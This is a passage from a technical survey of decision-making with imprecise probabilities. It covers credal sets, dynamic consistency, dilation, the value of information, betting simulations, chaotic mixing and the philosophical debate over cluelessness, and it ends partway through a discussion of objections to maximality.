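The distribution that supports a policy may be one that nobody would believe after seeing the evidence. Lim and Park's *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this fact to test rules that statisticians choose before seeing any data. In one example trial, an old treatment succeeds in 550 of 1,000 patients and a new one in 99 of 100. The minimax-regret rule for this design takes the amount by which each treatment's success rate exceeds one half, multiplies it by the number of patients who received that treatment, and picks the treatment with the larger result. The old treatment scores 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 and the new one scores 100 × 0.49 = 49, so the rule picks the old treatment.

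The rule maximises expected utility under every least favorable distribution, and Lim and Park show that each of these distributions assigns probability 1 to the success rates differing by about 0.023. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019, so almost anyone who saw these results would want to depart from the rule.

They propose criteria that avoid such conflicts by construction. The agent needs a single probability distribution, μ, over the data it might see. For each possible result z, it also needs a set Q_z of distributions that it expects to use after seeing z. In the version that compares minimums, it picks the policy δ that maximises

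Σ μ(z) × (lowest expected utility of δ(z) over Q_z).

Each term involves only one result, so the action that is best at the start is also best once that result arrives, and the agent can solve the problem backward. The sets can come from methods other than Bayesian updating. For example, Q_z could contain the distributions over a confidence region. Lim and Park argue that a researcher may have sound expectations about a study's results without having probabilities for every underlying state of the world. However, an agent whose credal set includes conflicting probabilities for the data must choose a single μ before it can use the method.

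In the coin tree, μ assigns heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, and the agent uses the range from 0.25 to 0.75 after either result. The hedging plan now scores 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25, and taking the fixed payment scores 0.4. The agent plans to take the payment and still prefers it after the coin lands. But this result depends on letting p be 0.25 after heads and 0.75 after tails, an assumption related to rectangularity, even though the coin is unrelated to E. The agent is consistent, but it gives up a plan that was worth 0.5 under every distribution it started with.

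## Learning, and when information seems harmful

When a Bayesian agent learns that an event F has happened, it replaces its probability for any other event X with the conditional probability

p(X | F) = p(X and F) / p(F).

An agent with a credal set usually drops any distribution that gave F probability 0, then conditions each of the others in this way. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rule *generalized conditioning*.

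The rule can turn a precise probability into an imprecise one. In the suppliers' example, every distribution in the set gives the second supplier a 0.6 probability of being on time. The distributions differ only in x, the probability that both suppliers are on time, which is between 0.3 and 0.6. If the agent learns that the first supplier is on time, its probability for the second becomes x/0.7, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.86. If it learns that the first is late, the probability becomes (0.6 − x)/0.3, which ranges from 0 to 1. Either way, a single number becomes a wide range, an effect statisticians call *dilation*.

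### A report that an agent would pay not to hear

The best-known example of dilation in philosophy comes from Roger White (2010), who considers it a sign that something is wrong with credal sets. In a milder version of his example, someone tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight. E is an event independent of the coin, with probability e between 0.1 and 0.9. An observer then reports whether "heads" and E agree, meaning that both are true or both are false.

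The probability that they agree is 0.5e + 0.5(1 − e) = 0.5, whatever e is. The probability of heads after each report is therefore

- 0.5e / 0.5 = e if they agree, and
- 0.5(1 − e) / 0.5 = 1 − e if they disagree.

Before the report, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5. After either report, it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. In White's version, the agent knows nothing about the other event, and the range becomes 0 to 1.

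Suppose the agent can take a bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails. If h is the probability of heads, the bet's expected value is 5h − 2. Before the report, this value is 0.5, so the agent would accept. After either report, it ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, and an agent that uses Γ-maximin refuses because the worst case is below 0, the value of refusing. If the agent expects to hear the report before it decides, it can foresee that it will refuse, so it would pay up to 0.5 to decide without hearing the report.

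A Bayesian never has a reason to pay to avoid information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower a Bayesian's expected utility. Whatever the agent learns, it can still choose the option it would have chosen anyway, so it changes its choice only if another option is better by its updated probabilities. In the coin example, a Bayesian that was sure e was 0.9 would bet only if the report was "agree". That plan is worth 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, so the report is worth 0.75 to it. The report is worth the same if e is 0.1, and nothing if e is between 0.4 and 0.6. No distribution in the credal set gives the report a negative value, but the Γ-maximin agent would still pay to avoid it.

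### Ignorance about what the report means

White objects that the report seems irrelevant to the coin, because the agent knows so little about E. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that the report is irrelevant only if e is exactly 0.5. If e is high, "agree" is evidence for heads, and if e is low, it is evidence for tails. The agent doesn't know which, and the wide range represents this. A group of Bayesians who each had a different value for e would all begin with a probability of 0.5 for heads and disagree after the report, although none of them had reasoned badly.

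White also appeals to the *reflection principle*, which requires an agent's present probability to equal its expected later probability. He argues that if the agent knows its range for heads will be 0.1 to 0.9 whatever it hears, it should have that range already. But each distribution in the set satisfies the principle, because the average of e and 1 − e is 0.5. The agent's state of belief also depends on what it hears, even though its range for heads does not. After "agree", every distribution gives heads the same probability as E, and after "disagree", it gives tails the same probability as E. If the agent later learns that E happened, it will be certain of heads if it heard "agree" and of tails if it heard "disagree".

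Some of the oddity may not come from imprecision. Hart and Titelbaum (2015) point out that people struggle to judge what follows from learning that two statements agree, even when all the probabilities are precise. For example, a Bayesian with e = 0.9 who learns "agree" raises their probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9, which many people would not guess.

These replies give good reasons to accept the wider range. But they also mean that an agent can't use the width of a range to measure how much evidence it has, because here the range grows when the agent gains evidence. They don't settle whether the agent should pay to avoid the report.

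### How the decision rule creates the harm

After either report, the agent has the same range of values for the bet, −1.5 to 2.5, but different rules respond to it differently.

| Rule | Choice after either report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | refuse | the bet's lower expectation is below 0 |
| Levi's rule | refuse | both options are E-admissible, and refusing is more secure |
| Minimax regret | bet | betting falls short by at most 1.5, refusing by up to 2.5 |
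| Weighted extremes | bet if the weight on the upper expectation is above 3/8 | the weighted value is then positive |
| The three screening rules | either | the bet is better for some values of h and worse for others |

A minimax-regret agent with the same credal set as the Γ-maximin agent bets whether or not it receives the report, so it has no reason to pay to avoid it. Dilation alone therefore does not make information harmful.

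Even Γ-maximin gives a different answer if the agent applies it to whole plans before the report.

| Plan | Expected utility | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet after either report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bet only after "agree" | 2.5e − 1 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| Bet only after "disagree" | 1.5 − 2.5e | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent now chooses to bet after either report, and the report does it no harm. Under every distribution in the set, this plan is better than never betting. But to carry out the plan, the agent must take a bet whose lower expectation has become −1.5, so this is another case of dynamic inconsistency.

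The plan is worth 0.5 only if the agent can bet after either report. Suppose someone who knows e offers the bet only after the report that makes tails more likely. If e is 0.1, they offer it only after "agree", when it is worth −1.5, so the agent should refuse it. A designer should therefore not make an agent commit to betting unless the bet will be available after either report.

### What information is worth under different rules

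In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) distinguishes two quantities that analysts can easily confuse. The first is the range of values that the information would have for Bayesians who each held one distribution from the credal set, which is 0 to 0.75 in the coin example. The second is the value of the information to an agent that has the whole set and follows a particular decision rule. It equals the value of the best plan that can respond to the information minus the value of the best option without it. In the coin example, this is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for a Γ-maximin agent that commits to a plan, and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for one that decides after hearing the report.

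The value of information under a rule can also exceed the whole Bayesian range. In an example from Iskandar, one option pays 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other pays −1 and 1. The probability of the first state, x, can be anything from 0 to 1. Each option has a lower expectation of −1, while an agent that learns the state always gets 1, so knowing the state is worth 2 to a Γ-maximin agent. To a Bayesian it is worth 1 − |2x − 1|, which is never more than 1. The values differ because Γ-maximin evaluates each option at the distribution that is worst for that option, and the two options have different worst distributions. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the options, it can guarantee an expectation of 0 without knowing the state, and the value of knowing it falls to 1.

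Iskandar proves that information never has negative value under Γ-maximin if the available plans include those that ignore it. Without such plans, the value can be negative. In his example, an agent observes a signal but not the state, and each is either 0 or 1. One option yields 0. The other yields 1 if the signal and the state match and −1 if they differ. The credal set contains a distribution on which they always match, one on which they always differ, and every mixture of the two. An agent that must choose a different option for each signal can guarantee no more than −0.5, while an agent that may ignore the signal can guarantee 0.

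The theorem assumes that the agent evaluates whole plans at the start. An agent that reconsiders after each report, like the one that refuses the coin bet, ends up worse off even though it is free to ignore what it hears. Being free to ignore information protects a Γ-maximin agent only if the agent can commit to ignoring it.

The difference between these quantities can affect research budgets. Iskandar applies them to a model that compares standard care with a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Three estimates of the treatment's effect, two of the baseline risk and two of hospital mortality combine into 12 distributions, and the credal set contains these and all their mixtures. Under his reference distribution, removing all uncertainty about the model's inputs is worth £329 per patient. Across the set, this value ranges from £84 to £514, and under Γ-maximin it is £189.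 If research must be worth at least £250 per patient to be worthwhile, it qualifies under the reference distribution but not under Γ-maximin, and Bayesians who hold different distributions from the set would disagree about it. They would also disagree about which treatment is better. At a threshold of £50, they would all consider the research worthwhile.

The analyst has to search mixtures of the 12 distributions to find the top of this range. The distributions themselves give values of at most £349, but a mixture of two of them gives the maximum, £514. Under that mixture the treatments are equally good, so more information is especially useful. The lowest value always occurs at one of the original distributions.

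### Sets that start too wide

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.75 or 0.25, and w is the agent's probability that it is 0.75. After one head, w becomes

3w / (1 + 2w).

The probability after the toss is 0 if w was 0 and 1 if w was 1, and it takes every value in between as w varies. So if w ranges from 0 to 1 before the toss, the updated probability also ranges from 0 to 1, even after a thousand heads. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Walley accepted it as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, but he did not think such a set of probabilities was much use in practice. If w ranges only from 0.01 to 0.99, ten heads in a row raise the lower limit to 0.998.

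Leaving out the extreme probabilities is not always enough. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a coin's chance of heads by a *beta distribution*, which has two positive parameters, a and b. These act like counts of heads and tails that the agent has already seen. After k heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss lands heads is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

A credal set that contains every beta distribution never narrows, even though none of these distributions gives heads a probability of exactly 0 or 1. For example, the distribution that starts with a = 1 and b = 999,999 gives heads a probability of about 0.0001 after 100 heads in a row. However many heads the agent sees, some distribution in the set has a b large enough to outweigh them.

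The *imprecise beta model* avoids this by fixing a + b at some number s, the prior strength, and letting a be anything between 0 and s. The probability of heads on the next toss then ranges from

k / (n + s) to (k + s) / (n + s).

The width of this range is s/(n + s), which is 1 before any tosses and shrinks toward 0 as n grows. With s = 2 and 7 heads in 10 tosses, the range is 7/12 to 9/12, or 0.58 to 0.75. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, it is 0.69 to 0.71. An agent that uses this model can start with a range of 0 to 1 for the next toss and still learn quickly.

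The agent has to choose a value for s, and its evidence about the coin does not determine which. With s = 100, the range after 7 heads in 10 tosses would be 0.06 to 0.97. A small s makes the agent learn faster, but it leaves out firm opinions, such as that of an expert who has good reason to think that the coin is close to fair. The model is also not neutral about some questions. Peden and colleagues note that an agent with any set of this kind is certain from the start that an endless series of tosses will include at least one head and at least one tail.

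### Precise and imprecise agents in a betting task

*Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, describes simulations that measured how much imprecision worsens an agent's results while it is still learning. The full study is *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024).

In each game, an agent sees four tosses of a simulated coin and may bet on the fifth. A random price, δ, between 0 and 1 sets the payoffs. A bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ, and abstaining pays 0. An agent should therefore bet on heads if its probability for heads is above δ and on tails if that probability is below δ. The agents know that the tosses are independent and have a constant chance of heads, but they don't know what that chance is. They remember all earlier tosses. Each test lasts 1,000 games and uses a chance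 of heads of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

The precise agent, called Stan, starts with a = b = 1, so its probability for heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The researchers compared it with imprecise agents that used nine different decision rules. Stan earned the most on average. It consistently did better than every imprecise agent when the coin was strongly biased. With the other coins, some imprecise agents matched it, but none beat it. Stan was also the best at avoiding periods in which an agent's total losses exceeded its total winnings. Abstaining protected the cautious agents from some losing bets, but they also missed early winnings that could have covered later losses.

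Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024) give more detail about the bets in a follow-up study, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*. They ran 1,000 tests for each coin. Their imprecise agents used beta distributions from a = 1, b = 99 to a = 99, b = 1. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, these agents' probability for heads ranges from 25/125 = 0.2 to 123/125 = 0.984, while Stan's is 25/27 = 0.93. The table shows what each agent would do at that point if δ were 0.55, and how often it made each choice in 1,000 games when the chance of heads was 0.9.

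| Agent's rule | Choice in the example | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stan (expected utility) | heads | 899 | 101 | 0 |
| 3/4 weight on the upper expectation | heads | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | abstain | 856 | 119 | 25 |
| 3/4 weight on the lower expectation | abstain | 850 | 112 | 38 |
| Midpoint and lower expectation, weighted by the range's width | abstain | 840 | 102 | 58 |
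| Probability in the range closest to 0.5 | tails | 835 | 165 | 0 |
| Γ-maximin | abstain | 830 | 93 | 77 |
| Interval dominance, random choice among survivors | any of the three | 830, plus some random bets | 93, plus some random bets | some of 77 random choices |

An agent that knew the chance of heads would bet on heads in about 900 games, and Stan did almost exactly that. The best imprecise agent put a weight of 3/4 on the upper expectation, and the worst used Γ-maximin. In the example, the agent that acts on the probability closest to 0.5 bets on tails after seeing 24 heads in 25 tosses.

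Radzvilas and colleagues also tested agents that updated by Dempster–Shafer theory, which measures belief by a lower and an upper degree of support and has its own rule for combining evidence. In the same example, the range for heads ran from 0.206 to 0.976, slightly narrower than under generalized conditioning. The change had no detectable effect on the agents' earnings.

The conflict between these results and the reasons for using credal sets has been called the *ambiguity dilemma*. A more varied set of distributions represents ignorance better, but an agent that uses one learns more slowly and so makes worse decisions.

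Much of the gap, however, comes from the strength of the priors. Every distribution in the imprecise agents' set has a + b = 100, while Stan has a + b = 2. A precise agent with a = b = 50 would also learn slowly, with a probability for heads of only 74/125 = 0.59 after 24 heads in 25 tosses. The table's figure for Γ-maximin comes from this choice of priors. A Γ-maximin agent abstains when δ is inside its range, so if prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its chance of abstaining equals the width of the range, which is 98/(100 + n). Adding this up over 1,000 games gives 76.8 abstentions, in line with the simulations. An agent that used the imprecise beta model with s = 2 would abstain only about 2.9 times, even though its first range would be 0 to 1. Stan's probability is always the midpoint of that agent's range, so the two would seldom act differently.

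The follow-up study did not include such an agent. Its results are good evidence against a wide set of strong priors in a task like this one, but weaker evidence about imprecision in general. The task also suits Stan because the tosses are independent, the chance of heads never changes, and nobody sets the price to exploit the agent. A credal set is more useful when the agent doubts assumptions like these.

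### Dropping distributions that predicted badly

Some defenders of credal sets would change how agents learn. Under a rule called *Alpha Cut*, the agent drops any distribution that gave the evidence less than α times the highest probability that any of them gave it, then conditions the rest on the evidence. Generalized conditioning drops only those that gave the evidence a probability of 0. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's reliability threshold resembles Alpha Cut if the agent rates distributions by how well they predicted the data, but Alpha Cut makes comparing the distributions part of learning.

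Discarding distributions that gave the evidence too low a probability can overcome belief inertia. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.75 or 0.25, and the agent's probability w that it is 0.75 ranges from 0 to 1. Each distribution gives one head a probability of 0.25 + 0.5w, which is at most 0.75. If α is 0.75, the agent keeps only distributions that gave the head at least 0.75 times that maximum, or 0.5625, so w must be at least 0.625. After conditioning on the head, w ranges from about 0.83 to 1, whereas generalized conditioning would have left it at 0 to 1.

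But the agent has learned a great deal from one toss. Peden and colleagues object that, with α at 0.75 and the beta distributions from the simulations, a single head makes the agent drop every distribution that gave heads a probability below about 0.74, so it concludes that the coin is not fair. To keep a distribution that gives heads a probability of 0.5, α would have to be no higher than about 0.505, and the agent would then learn more slowly.

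They also tested Alpha Cut in the betting task, with α at 0.75 and a weight of 3/4 on the upper expectation. Its earnings did not differ significantly from those of generalized conditioning, and it still did worse than Stan when the coin was strongly biased. In their version, the agent makes a separate cut for each bet it considers, so the lower limits for heads and tails are each set at 0.75 times the corresponding upper limit. After 8 heads in 9 tosses, the range is 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and 0.69 to 0.92 for tails. At a price of 0.7, the agent bets on tails, as it would without the cut, while Stan bets on heads.

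These separate cuts cause two more problems. First, cutting can't raise the lower limit for heads above 0.75, so a long run of heads barely changes the range. With the beta distributions from the simulations, the range is 0.743 to 0.990 after 4 heads in a row and 0.748 to 0.998 after 293. Second, the agent can accept a certain loss. After 3 heads and 1 tail, its range is 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and 0.72 to 0.96 for tails. If someone offers it a ticket that pays 1 on heads and another that pays 1 on tails, each for 0.6, it buys both, paying 1.2 for a certain return of 1.

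The loss in this example depends on making a separate cut for each bet, although Peden and colleagues treat it as a problem for Alpha Cut itself. The agent could instead cut once, according to how well each distribution predicted the four tosses, and use the remaining set for both bets. Among beta distributions with a + b = 100, the probability of heads would then range from about 0.57 to 0.88 and the probability of tails from about 0.12 to 0.43, so the agent would not pay 0.6 for the ticket on tails. A single cut does not remove the objection about learning too much from one toss. The evidence in that case is one head, so both versions drop the same distributions.

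## Acts whose long-run outcomes are chaotic

Real acts, unlike those in the examples so far, continue to have effects after they first pay off. A delivery that leaves a minute late changes which cars meet at a junction, which people meet later that day and, eventually, who is born. An agent that tries to count such consequences may find that the expected utility of every option covers an enormous range. Chaos theory helps to distinguish the effects that cancel when the agent compares two options from those that do not.

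### How a small difference grows

Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) gives a sequence of numbers. If the first is 0.1, the next three are 0.36, 0.92 and 0.29. Each value determines the next, so the sequence is not random.

Two nearby values usually move apart. A step multiplies a small gap between them by almost 4 if they are close to 0 or 1 and shrinks it if they are close to 1/2. Over many steps, the typical factor per step is 2, so a gap of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to about 2ⁿ × 10⁻¹⁰ after n steps. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, the gap reaches order one, its largest possible size, after about 33 steps. *Chaotic sensitivity* is the rapid growth of tiny differences until a system's later course is entirely different.

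A change of variable makes the doubling exact. Let x = sin²(πa/2), where a also runs from 0 to 1. One step turns a into 2a if a is at most 1/2, and into 2 − 2a otherwise. Suppose one run starts at a = 0.4 and another at a = 0.4 + 10⁻¹⁰.

| Step | x in the first run | x in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| 20 | 0.345 | 0.346 |
| 28 | 0.345 | 0.386 |
| 30 | 0.345 | 0.197 |
| 32 | 0.345 | 0.930 |
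| 33 | 0.905 | 0.261 |

The first run alternates between 0.345 and 0.905 forever, while the second stays close to it for about 25 steps and then diverges. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten steps, because the error doubles each step on average and 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

### Mixing

An agent that cannot predict x at a late step can still predict how often x will be high. Suppose it knows only that a starts in a range of width 10⁻¹⁰, and it spreads probability evenly over that range. After 43 steps, the doubling has stretched the range to about 880 times the interval from 0 to 1, folded back and forth. The value of x is above 0.75 exactly when a is above 2/3, which is true on a third of each complete fold. Only the incomplete folds at the two ends can change that proportion, so the probability that x is above 0.75 is within 0.0005 of 1/3.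 A different starting range of the same width gives the same answer.

This behavior is called *mixing*. In a mixing system, the probability of an event B at time t, given that the system started in region A, approaches B's long-run probability as t grows:

P(B at t | A at 0) → P(B).

*Causation Beyond Manipulation* (Park 2025) applies this to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's question about whether a butterfly's flap in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Park holds the rest of the atmosphere fixed and considers the many precise ways in which the butterfly might flap or not flap. In both groups, a small and almost equal proportion of the ways lead to a tornado a month later, and these are finely scattered among the ways that don't. The flap therefore leaves the probability of a tornado almost unchanged. But if the butterfly flapped and a tornado followed, there would very probably have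 been no tornado without the flap, because tornadoes at a given place and time are rare and changing the flap is like drawing the outcome again at random.

Park contrasts this with a man in London who sneezes just before the tornado touches down. The sneeze doesn't change the tornado's probability either, but here the reason is that no version of the sneeze would have stopped it. An agent that maximises expected utility can treat the flap and the sneeze alike, but a constraint against causing harm might require it to treat them differently.

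Some acts change the probabilities themselves. If an act changed the rule from 4x(1 − x) to 2x(1 − x), x would settle at 0.5 and never again exceed 0.75, however it started. Park notes that the weather's rule is not fixed, because it changes with the seasons and the composition of the atmosphere. An act that changes the composition of the atmosphere can therefore make tornadoes more or less common, and mixing will not remove that effect.

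### Which distributions in a credal set mix

Mixing does not hold for every distribution. A distribution that puts all its probability on a = 0.4 makes x certain to be above 0.75 after 33 steps, but moving that probability to a = 0.4 + 10⁻¹⁰ makes x certain not to be. An exact starting point gives a probability of 0 or 1 at every later step. So if a credal set contains every distribution on some range of starting points, however narrow, the probability of a high x will eventually range from 0 to 1 and stay that wide.

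For smoother distributions, we can calculate how fast the starting point stops mattering. Add up all the rises and falls in a distribution's density over a, and call the total V. An even spread over a range of width w has a density that rises to 1/w and falls back to 0, so its V is 2/w. After n steps, the starting points form 2ⁿ equal cells, and x is above 0.75 for a third of each cell. A density can favor that third only by varying within the cell. It follows that the probability of a high x differs from 1/3 by at most

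2V / (9 × 2ⁿ).

For V = 2 × 10¹⁰, the limit is 0.0005 at step 43, and it halves with every further step. If one limit on V applies to every distribution in the credal set, the range for this probability narrows toward 1/3 at a known rate. Without a shared limit, the range may not narrow at all, even if every distribution in the set is smooth, because at any step some distribution may have started out too concentrated to have spread out yet.

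Park likewise restricts the result to distributions that do not vary too fast in a way tailored to one outcome, an approach that goes back to Henri Poincaré. Another exception arises in systems with several variables, where differences can shrink in some directions while growing in others. A distribution spread only along a shrinking direction never mixes. Park doubts that this matters for the butterfly, because the variables of a weather system influence one another. In a simulation of Lorenz's equations, a thin line of starting points spread over the whole region the system visits.

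A designer who represents a measurement by an interval and allows every distribution on it also allows the concentrated distributions. Limiting V is an extra judgment, much like fixing the prior strength in the imprecise beta model. This judgment is reasonable when neither the agent's evidence nor the process that sets the starting point distinguishes 0.4 from 0.4 + 10⁻¹⁰.

How long an agent must wait also depends on the system. Park puts the timescale of chaos at about 14 days for the weather and about 5 seconds for a double pendulum. Until mixing has gone far enough, an act can still shift the probabilities, though the agent may be unable to predict how.

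### Estimating what would have happened

An agent usually has to estimate a system's equations from noisy data. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues, 2025) tests how this affects estimates of what would have happened from a slightly different start. It uses simulations of three systems: Lorenz's model of convection in the atmosphere; the Rössler system, a simpler example of chaos; and logistic growth, in which a population grows and then levels off. This form of logistic growth is not chaotic, unlike the logistic map 4x(1 − x).

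The researchers simulated a system with random disturbances and noisy observations. From the observations they estimated the system's hidden states, its parameters and the disturbances. They then reran the system with the estimated disturbances but a different starting point. In the two chaotic systems, they changed one of the three variables by 10⁻⁴. In the growth model, they raised the starting population from 10 to 20.

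They compared the resulting runs with a reference run from the same changed start, using three treatments of the parameters:

| Parameters used | Approximate step at which the Lorenz runs leave the reference |
|---|---|
| True values | 500 |
| Best single estimates | 300 |
| Values drawn from the distribution of estimates | 10 |

The Rössler runs also diverged from their reference. The growth model's runs stayed close to their reference when the parameters were exact or slightly wrong. With sampled parameters they spread out, but the population levelled off by about step 1,000 and the errors remained moderate. For the chaotic systems, the same estimates reproduced the actual run quite well, so a good fit to the past did not show that an answer about a different starting point was reliable.

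Aalaila and colleagues describe their systems as nearly toy examples. They also gave the method favorable conditions by supplying the form of the equations and using Gaussian noise. Both sets of runs begin from the changed starting point, so the step numbers measure the method's errors, not the effect of the 10⁻⁴ change. The reference run also leaves out the random disturbances, so some of the gap would appear even if every estimate were perfect. For the growth model, a table lists a growth rate of 3.9 and a capacity of 1, but the text gives 0.5 and 100. Only the values in the text fit a population that grows from 10.

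The study scores individual runs step by step. An agent that needs only expected utility could mispredict every late step of a run and still get the long-run frequencies about right. Parameter errors are more serious for such an agent because they can change the frequencies. One parameter of the Lorenz system must exceed about 24.74 for the system to be chaotic, so an agent unsure of the parameter's value may not know whether it can rely on mixing.

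### One shared background or two separate ones

Suppose option A adds 1 unit of utility to the *background*, which is everything else that happens in the long run, and option B adds nothing. Suppose also that the background's expected value, z, ranges from −100 to 100 over the credal set.

If the background is the same whichever option the agent takes, A is worth z + 1 and B is worth z. Their ranges are −99 to 101 and −100 to 100, which overlap almost completely, so interval dominance keeps both. But A is better by exactly 1 under every distribution, so maximality and E-admissibility both reject B.

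Now suppose each option has its own background, and the expected values of the two backgrounds can vary independently between −100 and 100. The ranges for A and B are the same as before, but A − B now ranges from −199 to 201. Each option is best under some distribution, so both are maximal and E-admissible. Γ-maximin still selects A, because A's lowest expected value is −99 and B's is −100.

If A's background range widens slightly, to between −103 and 103, A's lower expectation falls to −102 and Γ-maximin selects B. The table assumes that Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule discards no distributions and that Levi's rule measures security by the lowest expected value.

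| Rule | Shared background | Separate backgrounds | Separate, with A's wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | both | both | both |
| Maximality | A | both | both |
| E-admissibility | A | both | both |
| Γ-maximin | A | A | B |
| Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule | A | A | B |
| Levi's rule | A | A | B |
| Minimax regret | A | A | A |
| Weighted upper and lower expectations | A | A | A if the weight on the upper expectation is above 1/3 |

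In the last column, A can fall short of B by up to 202 and B can fall short of A by up to 204, so minimax regret still selects A. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule would switch back to A if its threshold excluded values of A's background below −100, because A's lowest expected value would then be −99. When the backgrounds are separate, these choices depend on a few units at the ends of ranges 200 units wide. An agent this uncertain about the long run is unlikely to know the ends so exactly, so it should not put much trust in the result.

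The agent needs a limit on how much the expected values of the two backgrounds can differ under any one distribution, however large the backgrounds are. If that limit is d, then A − B lies between 1 − d and 1 + d, so A beats B whenever d is below 1.

Mixing can supply such a limit. Suppose the background is worth 100 if x is above 0.75 at step 43 and −100 otherwise, and the agent's choice slightly shifts the starting value. If every distribution has a V of at most 2 × 10¹⁰ under either option, the probability that x is above 0.75 is within about 0.0005 of 1/3 for each option. The two probabilities then differ by at most 0.001, so d is about 0.2 and A is better by at least 0.8 under every distribution. At step 33, the limit on V is too weak to show this. After that, d halves with each step, so the chaotic effects would matter in the long run only if the stakes roughly doubled at every step.

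Doubt about systematic effects does not cancel out the way chaos alone may. Suppose that A might raise the probability of the good background by 0.01 or lower it by 0.01, and the agent can't rule out either. A change of 0.01 is worth 2 units here, so A − B ranges from −1 to 3. Waiting does not shrink this range, and both options stay maximal.

### Cluelessness

Philosophers drew a similar distinction when asking whether anyone can judge acts by their total consequences. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that almost all the consequences of ordinary acts are hidden from us, because these acts affect who is born. He rejected the reply that unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation, because that reply assumes that possibilities we know nothing about are equally probable.

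In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves defended the reply for some cases. Helping someone across a road might lead to a disaster generations later, but so might not helping, and the agent has no more reason to expect disaster from one than from the other. She called this simple cluelessness and thought it need not trouble us. In complex cluelessness, the agent has reasons to expect systematic effects in both directions and cannot tell how to weigh them. For example, giving people bed nets to prevent malaria saves lives, but it may also change population size and economic growth, for better or worse.

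Mixing supports the simple case better than an assumption of equal probability does, because the cancellation follows from how the system behaves and holds for every sufficiently smooth distribution. But the cancellation requires a system that mixes, and human history may not be one. The map keeps returning to every part of its range, whereas extinct species do not come back and some institutions may last indefinitely. If an act makes a permanent outcome more probable, later chaos will not undo that effect.

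In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen combined complex cluelessness with credal sets. He compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. He argued that once long-run effects count, a credal set that fits the evidence may well contain distributions that rank the two charities in opposite ways. Under maximality, an agent that cares impartially about all consequences is then permitted to give to either.

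This case has the same structure as the example with separate backgrounds, and saving lives now corresponds to the extra 1 unit. That benefit settles the choice only if the systematic effects of the two gifts differ by less than 1 unit under every distribution. Nobody has shown that the difference is that small, though an agent could still prefer the malaria charity for reasons other than its total consequences.

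### DiGiovanni's case for maximality

Anthony DiGiovanni extended this conclusion from some pairs of acts to all of them in his series *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. An agent is *unaware* of possibilities that it has not conceived of, or has conceived of only in outline. His argument has three premises:

- An agent is justified in preferring one act on impartial grounds only if it can expect that an ideal reasoner, able to weigh all the consequences, would give that act a higher expected value.
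- If the agent's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, it cannot expect the ideal reasoner to rank the acts either way.
- For the total consequences of any two acts, the agent's understanding is that coarse.

He uses maximality to decide when an agent can expect such a ranking. On his view, each distribution in the credal set is one permissible way to weigh the considerations. If the distributions disagree about two acts, weighting them would be as arbitrary as choosing a single distribution. One act is therefore better than another only if it does better under every distribution in the set. When the backgrounds are separate, A − B ranges from −199 to 201, so neither act is better, and raising A's sure benefit from 1 to 10 would not change that.

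DiGiovanni claims only that an agent's reasons do not favor any one act on balance, not that the agent has no reasons. He argues that agents have some information about very large long-run effects, such as lasting changes to institutions, and that this information counts both for and against an act. His argument therefore does not rely on the mere possibility of unknown effects, and he could accept that butterfly effects cancel and still reach his conclusion. The same reasoning could in principle apply to a local choice, but he thinks the imprecision there is usually much smaller.

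### Objections and alternatives in 2026

Critics responded to this argument during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an online event from 17 to 23 August 2026. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the accompanying competition drew 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, gave prizes to three essays but withheld a larger prize because no essay had significantly changed their minds. Mogensen and DiGiovanni had both published arguments for cluelessness, so the judges' verdict is weak evidence that the objections fail.

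**Lotteries.** Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument that uses the result about randomising. If the credal set is closed and convex, an act that is not best under any distribution in the set is worse than some lottery over other acts. An agent that accepts maximality should therefore prefer that lottery, so some preferences are justified. Thornley recommends avoiding acts that are never best and choosing one that is the only best act under some distribution.

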